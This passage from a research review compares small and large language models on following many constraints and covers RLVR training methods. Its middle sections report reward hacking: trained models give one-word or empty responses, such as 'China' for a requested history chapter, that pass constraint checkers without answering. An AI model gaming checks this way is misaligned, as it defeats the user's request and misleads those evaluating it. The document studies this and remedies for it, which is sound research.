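Contradictory constraints might explain some of this. The program that generates the tasks does not check whether a task's constraints conflict. Without sections to separate them, two requirements that are hard to combine, such as writing in German and using certain English words, apply to the same text. That would limit any model's score and so hide differences between models. Kimi K3's average of 84 shows that any such limit is well above GPT-5.5's score.

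### Earlier tests with many instructions

In ManyIFEval, Harada and colleagues gave ten models up to ten constraints on the same writing task. The models included three small or nearly small ones (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), Qwen2.5-72B, and closed models such as GPT-4o. The per-constraint pass rate fell only slightly as constraints were added, and the models ranked in the same order on it as on the joint pass rate.

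That pattern fits the explanation that small models only start lower, but Harada and colleagues had made the test easier. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types and dropped those that models rarely met or that often conflicted with others.

IFScale went up to 500 constraints. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write a business report containing a list of required words, each of which counts as one constraint. They ran each list length five times. They describe three shapes of decline:

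- **Threshold:** near-perfect performance up to about 150 words or more, then a steeper fall. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this.
- **Linear:** a steady fall across the whole range, as in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- **Exponential:** a steep early fall that levels off at 7% to 15%, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

The table shows the share of required words that seven models included, in percent, and the number of words this represents.

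| Model | Parameters (billions) | List of 10 | List of 100 | List of 500 | Words included from 100 | Words included from 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unpublished | 100.0 | 98.4 | 68.9 | 98 | 345 |
| GPT-4.1 | Unpublished | 98.0 | 95.4 | 48.9 | 95 | 245 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Unpublished | 100.0 | 80.0 | 27.2 | 80 | 136 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Unpublished | 94.0 | 51.6 | 16.2 | 52 | 81 |
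| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Unpublished | 98.0 | 43.4 | 8.5 | 43 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 (22) | 100.0 | 77.6 | 20.9 | 78 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 (17) | 100.0 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 27 | 34 |

In these results, small models seem to lose constraints faster. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano were 4 points apart with ten required words and 44 points apart with 100. The names suggest that nano is the smallest GPT-4.1 model. Jaroslawicz and colleagues conclude that larger models generally do better, with several exceptions. Llama 4 Scout, which did worst with 500 words, is a large model with 109 billion parameters in total.

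The last two columns suggest a simpler reason for the exponential shape. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the required words whether the list had 50, 100, 250 or 500. Its response time hardly changed either, so it probably wrote reports of similar length each time. If a model writes a one-page report whatever the request, the share of required words it includes has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the list. The decline may therefore reflect how long a response the model was trained to write, as well as how many requirements it can track.

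With 500 words, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4's score from 44.6% to 52.1% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's slightly, from 42.9% to 39.9%.

Current frontier models included every word on IFScale's 500-word list, according to *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems. When Arize extended the list, GPT-5.5 included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half of 2,000. Arize tested no small models, so its results don't show whether they have improved as much.

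*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) treats IFScale and ManyIFEval as independent evidence that compliance falls as instructions are added. Both benchmarks show this decline, but their results differ on whether it is faster in weaker models.

### What could reconcile the results

#### The type of constraint

In Vasileva's test of up to 12 constraints, GPT-5.5's joint pass rate dropped below half at seven constraints, yet the same model can include thousands of required words in a report. Including one word is easy and doesn't conflict with including another, so almost any model starts near 100% on that task and its pass rate can drop a lot. IFBench's constraints are so hard that Qwen3.5-4B fails four out of five of them even when they appear alone. Its pass rate therefore has little room to fall as constraints are added, which can make its decline look gradual.

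#### Keeping constraints apart

LIFT-Bench's outlined tasks also require the model to apply each constraint in the right section, whereas each item in a long rubric list applies to the whole response. This may be why weaker models in LIFT-Bench fell further behind as other sections filled up, while the per-item gap between Qwen3.5-4B and the 27B model stayed constant up to 20 items.

Separate evidence suggests that larger models are better at this kind of tracking. Kutomanov reviews an experiment by Wang and Sun, who gave models a stream of updates to several named values and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell as the number of interfering updates grew. Model size significantly predicted performance, but maximum input length did not.

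#### Judges and programs

In LIFT-Bench, adding judged constraints lowered GPT-5 nano's score more steeply than adding programmed ones, while GPT-5.5's score declined mildly with both. Judged constraints mostly concern content, so the small model may be worse at covering everything requested than at satisfying checks on form.

However, the judge is lenient. When Goldstein and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 305 responses, it accepted 45 of the 78 that the humans had rejected. Lenient judging usually helps weaker models more, since they make more mistakes for the judge to miss. GPT-5 nano's true decline on judged constraints could therefore be steeper than the measured one.

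GPT-OSS-120b, one of the three judges in *COMPLEXIF*, had a similar bias. It scored Qwen3.5-4B 3.9 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 3.4 points lower. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, so the true gap between small and large models on rubric items may be wider than 4 points.

#### The length of the response

Long outputs are hard for large models too. Kutomanov's review describes LongGenBench, which places requirements at particular points in a response of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Models missed noticeably more requirements after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B met only 24% of these requirements in 16,000-token responses, and about 45% of the long responses degenerated into repetition.

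LIFT-Bench and IFScale both call for, or at least reward, longer responses as the number of constraints grows, so neither separates the effect of response length from the effect of constraint count. A small model that writes too little for the task will miss constraints for that reason alone. Separating the two effects would require keeping response length fixed while adding constraints, and reporting per-constraint pass rates at each size.

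## Can training close the gap in constraint following?

Training can raise a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters to the level of much larger models on the kinds of constraint it was trained on, and narrow the gap on new kinds. But some of the gain comes from responses that pass the constraint checks without answering the request. When the reward also protects answer quality, more than half of the gain on new kinds of constraint disappears. No published experiment has trained small and large models similarly enough to show whether size explains the remaining gap.

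### How RLVR works on constraints

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards that a program calculates. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the method under that name and applied it to maths problems and to constraints from IFEval's list. One round of training on constraints works like this:

1. **Sample a prompt.** Take an ordinary request and add one or more verifiable constraints.
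2. **Generate responses.** The model writes several responses to the prompt, using sampling so that they differ.
3. **Run the checkers.** A short program tests each response against each constraint.
4. **Reward.** Each response gets a number based on the constraints it met.
5. **Update.** The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that responses with high rewards become more probable and those with low rewards less probable.

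Suppose a model writes four responses to the kettle request that meet four, three, three and two of its four constraints. If the reward is the share of constraints met, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments below, compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.75. It makes the first response more probable and the last less probable, and leaves the other two roughly as they were. If all four responses had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

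Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, and an all-or-nothing reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where v is the reward for response y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the model π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. With a small β the model drifted further and usually did worse on average across a wide set of benchmarks, even as it improved on the skill in training.

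### Practised constraints and new ones

Pyatkin and colleagues extended the method with a set of training constraints called IFTrain. They added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to between 60,000 and 100,000 requests, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictions. The training data excludes IFBench's constraint types, so IFEval measures gains on practised constraints and IFBench measures gains on new ones. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training. Base models have no "before" scores because they lack the chat format that the tests need.

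| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own RLVR stage | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

The trained Tülu model matches the 92.1% that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored on IFEval in Dong and colleagues' test. Its 44.6% on IFBench is close to the 43.3% that Sun, Zheng and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model with more than three times as many parameters, though the set-ups differ. A small model with this training can therefore reach the score of a larger model without it on both tests.

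Training removed a smaller share of the Tülu model's failures on new constraints, 26% on IFBench compared with 59% on IFEval. Its pass rate on IFBench rose from 7% to 48% for word constraints, from 35% to 64% for format constraints, and from 13% to 37% for sentence constraints, so it still fails word and sentence constraints more than half the time. IFBench's constraints are also only partly new, because Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to practise skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting, and IFBench tests some of the same skills with different constraints.

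Two of their other experiments compare practised and new constraints more directly. In one, they trained on all of IFTrain plus varying numbers of IFEval's 25 constraint types. Adding more IFEval types raised the IFEval score but made less difference to IFBench. In the other, they compared GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a response that meets every constraint over one that does not. With the same starting model and prompts, GRPO scored 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%).

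The highest IFBench scores in the table come from base models that learned to reason before answering. But training a base model only on constraints leaves it poor at other tasks. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way solved 15.3% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 83.2% for the trained Tülu model. The Qwen model also won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

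### Passing the checks without answering

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 180 steps on IFTrain and, separately, on LIFT-Train, their own set of 34,258 document-writing tasks. They then tested both versions on five benchmarks. Two of these, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, come from neither training set. AdvancedIF grades responses against expert-written criteria, and ComplexBench uses yes-or-no questions about instructions that combine several requirements. The table gives scores out of 100, with the change from the original model in brackets.

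| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

Each training set raised the scores on tests that resemble it and barely changed the rest. LIFT-Train nearly doubled the LIFT-Bench score, but the same program generated the training and test tasks, and the same scoring rule determined both the training reward and the test score. The changes on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that IFTrain did harm.

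The responses are much stronger evidence. Goldstein and colleagues tracked 200 responses to held-out prompts throughout training. With IFTrain, the median length fell from 114 words to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390, while the reward rose to its maximum. By step 390, 38% of responses scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned full reward.

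This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward while defeating the reward's purpose. IFTrain's checkers test only the constraints, so a one-word response passes a limit on how often a word may be repeated. Once the model produces such a response by chance, RLVR makes it more probable because it scores well. Later in training, the model also wrote empty section headings and repeated single phrases at length.

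Some of the 16-point gain on IFBench therefore probably comes from responses that meet the constraints without answering well, since IFBench's checkers don't assess the answer either. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B on constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Averaged over the five set-ups, the IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a 1-to-10 scale, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol without regard to the constraints.

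Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because a constraint such as using every word only once makes any answer worse. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. The constraints cannot explain that loss, because the model had been giving better answers that met them.

Reward hacking also occurs in large models. When Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This reply scored 2.0 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

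### Rewarding the answer as well

LIFT-Train avoids the problem by rewarding content as well as format. It uses the same kind of task and the same scoring as LIFT-Bench, with a language model judging whether a document covers the requested content. With this reward, the median response stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

Goldstein and colleagues' scoring formula can give more than half of the maximum score to a response with perfect format and no real content, although they say such a response scores close to zero. Suppose every section has two content constraints and two format constraints, such as writing in German and using the word "tournament" three times. A document with the right headings and a few German sentences stuffed with the keyword would earn 0.1 for following the outline and half of the 0.9 for the other constraints, or 0.55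 in total. A response with the same format and real content earns up to 1, so training favours it and does not collapse into producing well-formatted text without content.

LIFT-Train differs from IFTrain in topics and prompt format as well as reward. As a control, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version without outlines, whose prompts look like IFEval's but whose reward still includes content. Responses did not get shorter in that run either, so the reward is the most likely explanation. However, the judge accepts many responses that people reject, and a model trained on its judgments for long enough might learn to exploit this. Checking response length would not reveal the problem.

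#### Remedies that need no judge for each constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues found the same trade-off. Training on the checkers alone cut the Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. They then added a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. The win rate recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench accuracy was 30%, compared with 44.6% without the reward model and about 25% before training. IFEval accuracy fell less, from 92.2% to 86.1%.

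Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses only the original model. Its starting point is Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a response y, given a request x and constraints c, is

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The checkers cover p(c | y, x), which is whether the response meets the constraints. They ignore p(y | x), which is how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone. "China" does perfectly on one factor and terribly on the other. CALIF adds the missing factor in three steps:

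1. Before training, the original model answers each request once with its constraints and once without.
2. A program calculates how probable each answer is, per token, given only the request. The constrained answer usually sets a lower limit and the unconstrained one an upper limit.
3. During training, a response between the limits gets its checker reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it met at least one constraint. Below the lower limit it gets only the checker reward, and above the upper limit it gets nothing.

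The upper limit matters because a model can make its text more probable by repeating itself. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded probability, Qwen3-1.7B's average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, much of it repetition, and quality fell by half. The bonus may be effective despite being small because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. If several of them pass the checks, the bonus determines which becomes more probable.

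| Average over five set-ups | Before training | Checkers only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench accuracy (%) | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| Answer quality (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

CALIF kept 7.7 of the 18 points that the checkers alone added, and the reward model kept about 5 of 19. The points kept are rough estimates of how much better the models became at following new constraints while still answering properly. These estimates may be too low, since a remedy can also hold back useful learning.

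Scoring content during training does not always reduce accuracy on constraints. *VerIF* (2025) combined program checks with a language model's judgement and reached 84.5% on IFEval, compared with 74.7% using only the programs and 76.2% using only the language model. IFEval scores also rose for most constraint types that were missing from the training data.

### Training larger models the same way

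Tülu 3 is the widest comparison across sizes, because Lambert and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 base models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters through the same stages. The data for the RLVR stage was half prompts with constraints (about 15,000) and half maths problems. The table gives IFEval scores in percent for these models and for Meta's own tuned versions of the same base models.

| Parameters (billions) | Tülu 3 before RLVR | Tülu 3 after RLVR | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
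|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 80.6 |
| 70 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| 405 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 88.4 |

The IFEval gap between the 8B and 70B models is less than a point with the Tülu recipe and over 7 points with Meta's. The gap is smaller with the Tülu recipe mostly because its 70B model scores nearly 5 points below Meta's, while its 8B model scores only about 2 points above Meta's. Tülu's RLVR stage added at most 1.3 points at any size, or about seven of IFEval's 541 prompts.

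This training stage also differed by model size. Lambert and colleagues used a third of the learning rate for the 70B model and found that it stayed unusually close to its starting point throughout. They also chose the final 8B checkpoint partly by its IFEval score, which tends to inflate the result.

Yoon and colleagues gave their two sizes of Qwen3 more nearly equal training, with identical settings when the models did not reason. The table shows the percentage of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion.

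| Model | Before training | Checkers only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1 | 12.4 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | 23.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 41.1 | 44.6 | 46.2 |

Here equal training did not close the gap. Without reasoning, the 4B model led by 12.8 points before training, 16.6 after training on the checkers and 14.8 after CALIF. With reasoning, the corresponding leads were 17.3, 21.0 and 19.7 points. The increases of about 2 points under CALIF may be noise, but the smaller model showed no sign of catching up on these broader requirements. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about whether training could close the gap between a 7B model and a 70B one. Turning on reasoning helped more than either kind of training.

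Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on LIFT-Train for the same 180 steps as the 7B model. The 32B model's score rose from 67 to 91 across all ten sets of LIFT-Bench tasks, while the 7B model's rose from 42 to 82. The gap shrank from 25 points to 9, but part of this is a ceiling effect. Training removed a slightly larger share of the 32B model's failures (74%) than of the 7B model's (69%).

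After this training, the 7B model scored about the same as Qwen3.8 (83), which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The similar scores reflect how closely the training tasks match the test more than how well the two models follow instructions in general, since the 7B model improved by less than a point on AdvancedIF.

The 32B model was also from a newer generation than the 7B model and, unlike it, reasoned before answering. Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained too, would be a fairer comparison, but the paper reports no benchmark scores for it.

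### Fewer, better examples or all of them?

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* tested whether careful selection of example responses can make up for a small training set. It tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two collections of examples, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM, using either a whole collection or the 10% ranked best by one of five selection methods.

On most other benchmarks, training on the best 10% of the data gave better results than training on the full set. Llama solved 55.2% of the GSM8K problems after training on the best 10% of Alpaca-GPT4, and 47.5% after training on all of it. On IFEval, the full set did better in all four combinations of model and dataset. With Alpaca-GPT4, Llama averaged 48.8% across IFEval's four scores with the full set and 42.4% with the best 10%. The smallest gap was about one point, for Llama with WizardLM.

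The paper concludes that following constraints depends more on covering enough kinds of instruction than on the quality of each example. That fits Pyatkin and colleagues' finding that training on a larger and more varied set of constraints helps models follow new ones. But every model made three passes through its data, so models trained on the full set took ten times as many training steps as those trained on a 10% subset. Training on the subset for thirty passes would show whether the extra examples or the extra steps helped. The experiment included no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so it cannot show whether large models need less data.

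### A limit of size or a limit of training?

If small models trail large ones because of their training, the gap should keep shrinking with more data, more steps and better rewards, and disappear once both have learned all they can. If size is the limit, small models should level off below large ones. No run described here shows a model levelling off on new constraints while still answering the request properly.

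A small model can learn from fewer prompts than a large one in the same number of training steps. On a set of prompts with up to five constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B met every constraint 6% of the time and Qwen-72B did so 26% of the time. With an all-or-nothing reward and 16 responses per prompt, GRPO learns from a prompt only when some responses pass and others fail. If the responses were independent, the 8B model would produce at least one success on 63% of prompts and the 72B model on 99%. The small model could therefore look limited by its size when it needed only a longer run or partial credit for meeting some of the constraints.

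Equal training reward also does not prove equal ability. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on maths problems, starting from a weaker and a stronger version of the same 8B model. Both reached the same training reward, but the model that started stronger usually did better on the test.

A decisive experiment would train one family of models at several sizes, from about 1 to 70 billion parameters, with the same data and a reward that covers content as well as constraint following. Each run would continue until the score on held-out constraints stopped rising, and the comparison would use either reasoning for all models or reasoning for none. The test would use constraint types that no public training set contains and count a response as a success only if it met the constraints and answered the request.

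It would also need far more prompts than IFBench's 300, which give a score near 45% a margin of error of almost 6 points. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models 80% of the time would take about 1,500 prompts, or fewer if the analysis compared the models prompt by prompt.
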